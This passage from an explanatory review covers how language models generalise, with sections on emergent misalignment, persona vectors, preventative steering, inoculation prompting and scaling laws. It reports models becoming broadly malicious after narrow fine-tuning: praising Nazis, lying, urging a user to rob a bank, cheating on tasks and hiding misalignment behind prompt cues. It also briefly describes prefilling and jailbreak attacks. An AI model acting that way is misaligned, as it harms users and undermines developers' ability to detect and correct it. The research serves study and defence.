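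Larger models gave the general answer more often. On some tests, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 kept giving the shallow one. For instance, it scored near zero throughout pre-training when asked to count letters after examples that all had the same answer. The larger OLMo 3 often generalised on the same questions, but its scores were prone to sudden collapses. Larger models also use more computation for each token, and they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models after the same amount of computation rather than the same number of tokens.

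The swings were also surprisingly specific, in that a checkpoint's score on one test could be a poor guide to its score on a similar one. On the test with reversed labels, the correlation across checkpoints between two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was only 0.43. Between film reviews and questions sorted by topic, it was close to zero. Scores on paraphrases of the same reviews were strongly correlated. Wen and colleagues suggest that the general rule is the same for both collections but the pull of the shallow pattern differs, because IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words like "happy" and "sad" that suggest the usual label. Correlations were higher in the larger models, so their rules may be somewhat more general.

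Shallow patterns and general rules may compete separately in many different cases within a model, and either can prevail in each case. It is therefore misleading to think of the model as having two modes, despite the name.

Wen and colleagues tested whether several measures of the complexity of a model's activations and gradients could predict generalisation, since simpler solutions are often thought to generalise better. When they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with generalisation were 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers gave about 0.4 with the same selection method. Some checkpoints that generalised well looked simple by these measures, and others looked complex.

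### Choosing checkpoints and data

A developer can use the swings without understanding them. Companies normally continue from the final pre-training checkpoint, but an earlier one may generalise better. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, because the earlier one did consistently better on their tests. They then fine-tuned both on mathematics, using the recipe from Ren and colleagues, and tested them on GPQA's science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. Both scores are low, since guessing among four options gives 25%, but the difference is large for two nearby points in the same training run.

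In a second comparison, they fine-tuned the checkpoints on 50,000 general examples, 1,000 of which were about safety. They then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply to a harmful request so that the model continues from them. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for resisting these attacks and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the other checkpoints they tried, including the final ones from pre-training and from the stage after it. The extra training had improved the models on tasks similar to the fine-tuning data, but not on these two tests.

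Choosing a checkpoint this way takes little compute, because the six tests only require prompting the model. But the evidence comes from one model and two checkpoints, which the researchers picked because they scored very differently on the tests. It would be more convincing if someone ranked dozens of checkpoints from several models before fine-tuning them all.

They also tried to control the swings by choosing the data. They identified which parts of the original pre-training data had preceded improvements on the rising sums and which had preceded collapses. They then trained copies of an intermediate checkpoint further on each kind of data, or on random data. With random data, the model kept switching between the general and shallow answers. The data associated with improvements kept it on the general answer, and the data associated with collapses kept it on the shallow one.

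This is the best evidence that the data in each stretch of training matters, and it helps explain the puzzle about shuffling. But Wen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they used the same toy test to choose the data and to judge the result. Even two collections of film reviews were only weakly correlated, so data that stops a model from continuing a count might not reduce its reliance on other shallow patterns. The experiment also doesn't show what the helpful data had in common.

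### Data that favour a general rule

One possible explanation is diversity. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on abstract pattern puzzles. The network is given three tokens that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB, then two more tokens, and has to complete the second group by the same rule. After "red blue red, cat dog", the answer is "cat" (ABA), and after "red blue blue, cat dog", it is "dog" (ABB). The real puzzles used new arbitrary tokens each time.

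They wanted to know whether a network represented the roles A and B themselves or relied on statistics about particular tokens. To find out, they averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples. They then took a new ABA example, subtracted the ABA average from its activations and added the ABB one:

z ← z − z̄_ABA + z̄_ABB

If the network uses an abstract representation of the rule, its answer should change from "cat" to "dog" even though the prompt is the same. The flip rate is the share of examples in which the network switches to the other rule's answer.

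More diverse data gave higher flip rates. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the flip rate was 0% when the network first became accurate. It was 5% with 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. Adding rules had a similar effect. With 100 tokens, going from two rules to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. The number of training examples mattered too, but networks trained on very few examples also failed on new ones, so their low flip rates are less surprising.

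Another experiment deliberately gave networks a shortcut. During training, some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B. If this is true of every token, a network can identify the rule from the third token alone, without using how the tokens relate to one another. As the share of such tokens rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, but accuracy on new examples of the same kind stayed near perfect. The shortcut showed only when Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles, and networks with a small vocabulary then failed. Those with a large vocabulary still answered correctly, even when every token had appeared in only one role during training. A large vocabulary presumably makes it harder to learn a separate fact about each token than to learn the rule.

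The architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention, the component that lets a transformer relate tokens to one another, also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. Diversity had a similar effect on a second puzzle, in which the network had to remember which attribute belonged to which name.

Networks with small vocabularies eventually switched to the abstract mechanism if training continued long after they had become accurate. This resembles grokking, except that these networks could already handle new examples before the switch. Li and Webb did not use weight decay, so the weight penalty in Varma and colleagues' explanation can't have caused the switch. They did use dropout, which randomly turns off parts of the network during training and may also favour general solutions.

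Their results on model size seem to conflict with those from OLMo 3, where it was the smaller model that kept relying on shallow patterns. With a vocabulary of 50, a network with 86 million parameters first learned the statistical solution, and its flip rate was still 0% when it became accurate. A network with about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate. This smaller network took longer to learn the task but seemed to learn the abstract mechanism directly, perhaps because it didn't have the capacity to store the statistics.

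Both findings could be right. The small network had to learn only one puzzle, and the general rule was the most compact way to solve it. A language model has to fit thousands of skills into the same weights. A shallow pattern such as repeating the last answer is useful in many kinds of text, so it may take up less room than a general rule that is rarely needed. If so, adding capacity could help in one case and hurt in the other. Li and Webb's networks also reproduced only part of the mechanism that others have found in large language models, and nobody has yet repeated their diversity experiments on ordinary text.

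## Why does narrow training change behaviour elsewhere, and can steering during training prevent it?

A model that can repeat a fact but not use it has generalised too little. Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite failure, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations.

### Lessons that spread too far

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of the model's developers and users. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in the original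 experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. So the security holes alone don't explain the change. It apparently also mattered that the user hadn't asked for them.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before this result came out found it highly unexpected.

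The size of the effect depends on the model and the data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of general questions before fine-tuning, 4% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and between 20% and 26% after fine-tuning on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

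Harmless training data can also change behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model took on a 19th-century persona in general conversation, an example of what they call weird generalisation. They reported a much weaker effect in open models, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found the persona in only 8.1% of answers from Qwen3-8B.

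Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

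OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. They could also spread from one model to the next, because OpenAI reused model-written responses as fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of goblins. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these two routes contributed to the spread.

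### Why a broad change can be cheaper than a narrow one

A model can fit the insecure code either by learning a narrow rule, to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or by becoming malicious in general, which also makes insecure code more likely. The training data don't distinguish between these, just as the worksheet in the first section didn't distinguish arithmetic from counting.

The usual explanation is that the broad change requires a smaller adjustment to the model than the narrow one. Pre-training text contains plenty of malicious characters, so the model already has a direction in its activations for behaving like one. Fine-tuning can produce the broad change just by pushing activations along that direction, while the narrow change also requires a condition that limits the push to code. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026, as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, that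 general misalignment takes smaller changes to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. This resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training favours the circuit that produces the same result with smaller weights.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a direction by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Adding the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

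The strongest of the ten, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the researchers' collection.

Their reinforcement learning experiments support the same conclusion. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and can't teach a model how a villain talks, so the model must have learned that earlier. Some of the models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

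A rival explanation, that fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, can't fully account for the misalignment. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the normal version. Ordinary fine-tuning does seem to erode safety training somewhat, since Qwen2.5-7B gave slightly more misaligned answers even after training on secure code (1.3%).

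### One direction, whatever the text

If fine-tuning mostly pushes along an existing direction, a very simple change to the model should be enough. LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that trains a few added weights, can be restricted to "rank one". The change to a weight matrix is then ΔW = b·aᵀ, so for an input x the output changes by

ΔW·x = (a · x)·b

The push is always in the direction b, and the input affects only its size. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of this kind. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied it using rank-one adapters on nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model.

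*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that an even simpler change is enough to produce some related kinds of generalisation. In one task, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in various scenarios, without labelling it as risky, then tested whether the model would describe itself as a risk-taker. In others, the model had to work out which city or mathematical function a codename stood for.

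They used an ordinary LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 40 additions lay along the same line. The adapter had learned something close to a constant steering vector, which it applied even to the unrelated passage. This offers a simple explanation for why the behaviour spreads, because a vector added regardless of the text isn't confined to the training task.

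Wang, Engels and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly, without the adapter, and it worked as well as fine-tuning or better on these tasks. For the codenames, they added the vector only at the codename. Their vector for safe choices made words including "cautious" and "lowering" more likely. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also recovers fine-tuned behaviour with a single vector.

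However, training again from a different random start produced quite different vectors for the same function, so a vector that reproduces a behaviour is not necessarily the direction the model itself uses for it. Both the adapter and the vector failed on a further task, in which the model had to report that a trigger in the prompt made it take risks. None of these tasks was emergent misalignment itself, so the evidence on that comes from the rank-one adapters and OpenAI's features.

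Training can also push a model along the direction only if the model already has it. Wen and colleagues found that training on the same insecure code made some pre-training checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. They suspect that the representations that let narrow training change behaviour elsewhere break and recover during pre-training.

### Training only the narrow version

If the broad change wins because it is cheap, raising its price should leave the narrow one. Kaczér and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first adds a penalty to the training error for every departure from the original model's probabilities:

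L_total = L + λ · D_KL(new model, original model)

Here D_KL measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. The penalty prevented most of the general misalignment, but it also roughly halved the bad answers in the subject the model trained on, because it discourages wanted and unwanted changes alike. The researchers also fine-tuned models on algebra with the operators' meanings swapped. On the harder versions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%, while the penalised model stayed at 0% or 1%. According to their summary of Soligo and colleagues' work, a little further training without the penalty brings the general misalignment back.

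The second way is to mix in ordinary, harmless examples that contradict the broad change. The researchers scored each candidate example by how much less likely deliberately misaligned models were to give its answer than an aligned model was, and kept those with the largest gap. Mixing 5% of such examples into the training data removed about 94% of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact. So a model can learn a narrower behaviour when the data rule out the broad one, although later experiments with cues in the prompt have shown that it may still be broader than one would like.

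### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Chen and colleagues proposed a more surprising remedy in 2025. They first find a persona vector, which is a direction for a trait such as malice, sycophancy or making things up. The model answers a set of questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be helpful. The vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases:

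e = mean(h under the evil prompt) − mean(h under the helpful prompt)

Subtracting e from a finished model's activations makes the trait weaker. In preventative steering, developers instead add it while they fine-tune the model, and stop adding it when they deploy the model:

h ← h + α·e

It seems perverse to make a model more evil in order to stop it becoming evil. A sketch with one number shows why it can work. Suppose the training data fit best when the activations move a distance s along e. The weights supply a shift w and the steering supplies α, so the error is roughly (w + α − s)², which is smallest when

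w = s − α

Without steering, the weights learn the whole shift s. With α = s, the vector supplies that shift, so the weights learn none of it, and when the developer removes the vector the model shows the same level of the trait as before training. With a larger α, the weights learn a shift in the opposite direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method as removing the model's need to shift, while Kaczér and colleagues describe the weights as moving away from the trait to compensate. Both can be right, depending on α. The sketch assumes that e captures the trait completely and that the model has no other way of fitting the data.

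Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in the same year, does the reverse. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's directions, then

h ← h − U·Uᵀ·h

For a single direction u, ablation replaces h with h − (u · h)·u, which has no component along u. The model can't reduce its error by moving along u, because ablation always erases that movement, and the gradient through that point has no component along u. Preventative steering supplies the trait so that the model doesn't have to learn it, while ablation removes any benefit from expressing the trait along u. Ablation fails if the model can express the concept in some other direction. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, raises the same objection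 to deleting a concept's direction from the gradient.

### How well steering works

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B. The table averages their results over the four kinds of bad data (code, legal, medical and security). The last method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompts. The second column measures the narrow misbehaviour, which stands in for whatever a developer wants the model to learn, so a good method should score low in the first column and high in the second.

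| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained subject | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty for departing from the original | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |

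Preventative steering had the lowest rate of general misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote as often as it did without steering. This is roughly what one would expect if bad medical advice and general malice share a direction and insecure code depends on it less. Steering did not harm performance on benign fine-tuning tasks, and it did better than ordinary fine-tuning on questions in Faroese (48.8% against 41.6%). Each of these figures comes from a single run.

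Steering during training failed badly in reinforcement learning. Without steering, reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at strength 1, the model learned nothing, and at strength 5 its accuracy fell to 38%. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which steering can make worse, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses answers fixed in advance.

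In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the training data openly display the unwanted trait. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or made-up answers, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with steering of increasing strength. At the highest strength, sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, and making things up stayed at 70% or more in all three models. In terms of the sketch, s is much larger when the whole dataset teaches the trait than when the trait is a by-product, and the same vector cancels less of it.

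Steering also had an unintended effect on whether the models refused harmful requests. Scores hardly moved on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and the kind of check earlier work had relied on. But the vector for making things up cut the success rate of one standard set of attacks from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61% to 22% for Llama. Much of this improvement may just undo damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the models far easier to attack. The sycophancy vector had smaller, mixed effects. On Llama, it raised the success rate of the same attacks from 8.2% to 11.9%, but the model complied with fewer unsafe requests on a second benchmark.

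These were also single runs, so the small differences may be noise. But the large ones are hard to dismiss as noise, and they mean a persona vector can encode more than the trait it is named after.

### Changing only the prompt

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea without changing the activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every training prompt and left it out after training, the model still often wrote in capitals but almost always answered in English.

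The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked similarly against emergent misalignment. It almost eliminated the general misalignment caused by training on insecure code, on examples of cheating on tests, and on eccentric tastes in art and music, which surprisingly also make models misaligned. The models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so there is less pressure on the weights to change. In the sketch, the prompt supplies α. Two of their checks support this. A prompt of similar length and wording that didn't mention insecure code had no effect. And a prompt about Alice could inoculate a model against capitals only after they had trained the model to associate that name with capital letters. This also explains why insecure code for educational purposes seemed harmless in the original experiments,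 since the request accounted for the security holes.

The prompt has to bring out the trait to begin with, and it does this better in some models than in others. In the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt removed well under half of the general misalignment, though it worked better on a 32-billion-parameter version. Unlike steering, it did no harm in the reinforcement learning test, where accuracy was 91%. Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning for its own models, and *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction there in the misalignment that resulted from cheating on tasks.

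### Misalignment behind a cue

Most of these results come from questions unrelated to the training data, and a model can pass such a test and still have the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. With up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. This time 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, even when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

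Training on a mixture of recipes gave a similar result. A fifth were poisoned fish recipes and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It had learned to misbehave in contexts related to the sea, which is narrower than general malice but still much broader than fish recipes.

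Some apparent cures may therefore be less complete than they seemed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o to nearly normal scores with about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation, models could still be misaligned when prompts contained coding cues. Mixing selected harmless examples into the training data gave the best overall results in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of methods, but it may have the same weakness.

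Inoculation prompts can become cues for misalignment. After inoculation, the training prompt brings the misalignment back, and so do harmless prompts with a similar form, sometimes even ones with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Clarke and colleagues found that harmless data can make such a cue stronger. In their version of the bird experiment, every request for an archaic name came from a user called Michael. They added up to 20,000 requests from Alice or James, answered with names still in use. The share of 19th-century answers rose from 8.1% to 71.9% for prompts that mentioned Michael, and stayed low for prompts that mentioned other people's names. They got a similar result with an inoculation prompt. Misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% when all the training examples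 used it to 15.7% when only a fifth did.

They explain this with a simple regression. Let the strength of the persona be

y = a·(bird question) + b·(Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the archaic examples both are 1 and y should be 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 will fit, and training tends to give most of the credit to the bird question. The added examples have the bird question without Michael, and there y should be 0. Now a has to be 0 and b has to be 1, so Michael alone brings out the persona on any subject. It is a toy model of a language model, but it fits the other finding that unrelated harmless data do not produce the effect on their own.

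### What the internal methods add

Riché and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods so far, using nine set-ups in which a model had to learn one general habit but not another, such as answering in French without becoming misaligned. Among the established methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs. Concept ablation did less well on average, and a penalty for departing from the original model did worst, though the margins of error were wide.

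Steering had a clear advantage where a prompt couldn't bring out the trait. In one set-up, the training answers were in French but encoded in a cipher, and the model was supposed to learn only the French. Telling the model to use the cipher doesn't help, because it doesn't know the cipher. Another set-up involved hate speech, which the model refused to write even when told to. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in three set-ups of this kind, while preventative steering worked in two.

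But the method that worked in all three doesn't require finding a direction for the unwanted trait or understanding the model's internals. Riché and colleagues first train a small adapter on examples of the trait. They keep this adapter attached and frozen while a second one learns the task, then remove the first. In their tests, the basic version left no new backdoors, meaning innocent-looking prompts that bring back the trait, but it retained less of the wanted habit than steering or prompting did. An adapter of random numbers had no benefit, and an adapter for an unrelated trait was much less effective, so the adapter has to supply the right trait. The benefit of steering may therefore come more from supplying the trait strongly and removing it cleanly than from knowing where the trait is.

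There is better evidence for using internal measurements as a warning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared in their ordinary tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already become more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with 5% insecure code were misaligned when prompts contained a coding cue, so the feature may have reflected a real change that ordinary questions did not reveal. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had a misalignment score of 0%.

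This screening requires a trial run, because the researchers measure the feature in a model that has trained on the data. They also found the feature by starting from a known misbehaviour and a set of questions that elicited it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, but a developer who didn't know what to look for would have to pick them out of that list.

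## Does ignorance of how models generalise block principled improvement?

Experts didn't expect that training on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis. Researchers found out by training the model and asking it questions, which is how developers learn most things about their models. Some researchers see a general problem here, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers choose a model's training data, its objective (what training rewards) and its architecture.
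2. What they want is good behaviour on inputs that are not in the training data.
3. No theory connects those choices to that behaviour, except for predictions of the model's average error.
4. Developers therefore have to improve models by training them, testing them and adjusting their choices.
5. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so this process can't foresee failures that the tests miss.
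6. So until someone explains how models generalise, nobody can improve them on principle.

### Guess-and-check and "fix it in post"

McGrath, who set out Goodfire's plans for using interpretability in training, calls the current process "guess-and-check" because developers can't see how their choice of data or objective affects the result until an extremely expensive training run is over. He borrows a distinction from control theory. A toaster is open-loop because it runs for a set time whatever the bread looks like, while a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the room's temperature and adjusts the heating. McGrath thinks training is mostly open-loop and could become closed-loop if developers measured what a model was learning as it learned. He expects guessing to work even less well for reinforcement learning, where the training data comes from the model's own attempts and nobody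 can read it in advance.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film-making phrase. When a model misbehaves, developers ask what further training would remove the behaviour rather than why the model developed it. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures but not the model. They also cite evidence that safety training is brittle. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it, and users can sometimes get around it by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training text.

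Neither McGrath nor Biderman and colleagues deny that models have improved quickly. Biderman and colleagues write that the usual methods work but "optimize locally and opaquely", so success at one scale is a poor guide to success at the next. This claim is weaker than the conclusion above and easier to defend.

### Predict, intervene, design

Nobody can score a theory the way they would score a model on a benchmark, so Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by what researchers become able to do. They name three abilities, each of which depends on the ones before it.

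Predicting means forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it starts. Predicting which passages of its training data a large model will memorise is still an open problem. Earlier work tried to do this using smaller models and partly trained copies of the large one. The partly trained copies gave better forecasts, but neither method was good enough. Researchers had more success with a cruder prediction, made in advance, that models would be more likely to memorise text that came late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods did.

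Intervening means noticing that a training run is going wrong and redirecting it before it ends. For instance, if a model began to memorise private information, its developers could change the data before the memories became fixed.

Designing a model means choosing its properties first and then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their real share of it. Matching that share in the training pictures isn't enough, and according to Biderman and colleagues no existing training method gives the desired result. This property is much simpler than honesty or good judgement.

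They add that someone could have all three abilities without understanding anything. A curve fitted to past runs can predict the next run, and a long enough search can find a recipe that works. They also want explanations, but a developer who only wanted reliable models might be content with the abilities.

### What scaling laws predict

Prediction already works well for one property, the average error on new text. A scaling law describes how this error, the loss, falls as developers use more computation. In a common form,

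L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where C is the number of operations used in training and E is the error that would remain however large C became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants come from small runs. Suppose E is 0.5, and runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations give losses of 1.50, 1.39 and 1.29. The part above E is then 1.00, 0.89 and 0.79, so it shrinks by about 11% with each tenfold increase (b = 0.05). For a run of 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times larger than any of these, the predicted loss is 0.5 + 10^(−0.25) ≈ 1.06.

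Developers use such predictions to plan large runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. Similar laws cover the mixture of training data. One that Gan and colleagues review gives the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, as

L(r, s) = (A / r^α) · (B / s^β + C)

where r is that kind's share of the training data, s is the number of training steps, and the other symbols are constants to be fitted (C no longer means computation). If α were 0.1, doubling the share of code would multiply the loss on code by 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93. The premise that no theory links developers' choices to results therefore has a real exception, and it covers data as well as size.

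The exception doesn't cover a model's abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Since L = −ln p, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. No one could infer from the rise from 40% to 47% that a model would prove new theorems, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

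Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. The table gives figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
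| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest text-prediction loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and doesn't affect this loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends using loss to forecast how capable a model will be at the end of pre-training, but points to drawbacks in using it as a limit on development.

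Even within pre-training, an average over trillions of tokens can hide how a model is changing. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the overall loss curve was smooth, and researchers saw sudden improvements in particular skills only when they separated the loss by type of text. Similarly, the swings that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo 3 didn't show up in the model's ordinary benchmark scores.

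### Progress without a theory

The obvious objection is that developers have managed very well without a theory of generalisation. Spending more on computation isn't the whole reason either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much progress came from better methods. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, K, and assumed that

K = k·ln F + b

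where F is the computation used in training and b is the quality of the training recipe. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less computation. They estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, which gives

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, mainly because k comes from just three families of Llama models.

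People inside the companies give a similar account. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, also credits better algorithms with much of the gain. "Algorithmic" is a broad word here. Ho and colleagues count data as part of the recipe, so their estimate includes anything that gets more from the same computation, whether or not anybody knows why it works.

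The largest such gain came from reasoning models, beginning with o1. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best capability scores have risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Developers found this improvement through trial and error and didn't need a theory of generalisation. But Ho and colleagues show that extending the existing trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

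Trial and error is also less blind than the lottery comparison suggests. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes choosing experiments by their costs and likely benefits, then passing the useful results to the people who plan the largest runs. Developers therefore run many cheap experiments before an expensive training run. They also have some theory to guide them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point to methods for carrying settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones.

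In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human insight, as in chess and Go. Many people draw the stronger conclusion that researchers who study how models generalise are repeating the mistake of those who tried to program a grandmaster's knowledge into a chess computer.

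The comparison doesn't quite fit, because those programmers wrote down what they knew about chess, while a theory of generalisation would describe how learning works. Developers could use such a theory with any amount of computation. Scaling laws are knowledge of this kind, and they have made large runs easier to plan. McGrath similarly replies that he wants to put more computation into deciding what networks learn from each example, rather than write rules into them by hand. The lesson still sets a standard for such work, since a method that helps small models but not large ones won't be much use.

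### Could AI do the guessing?

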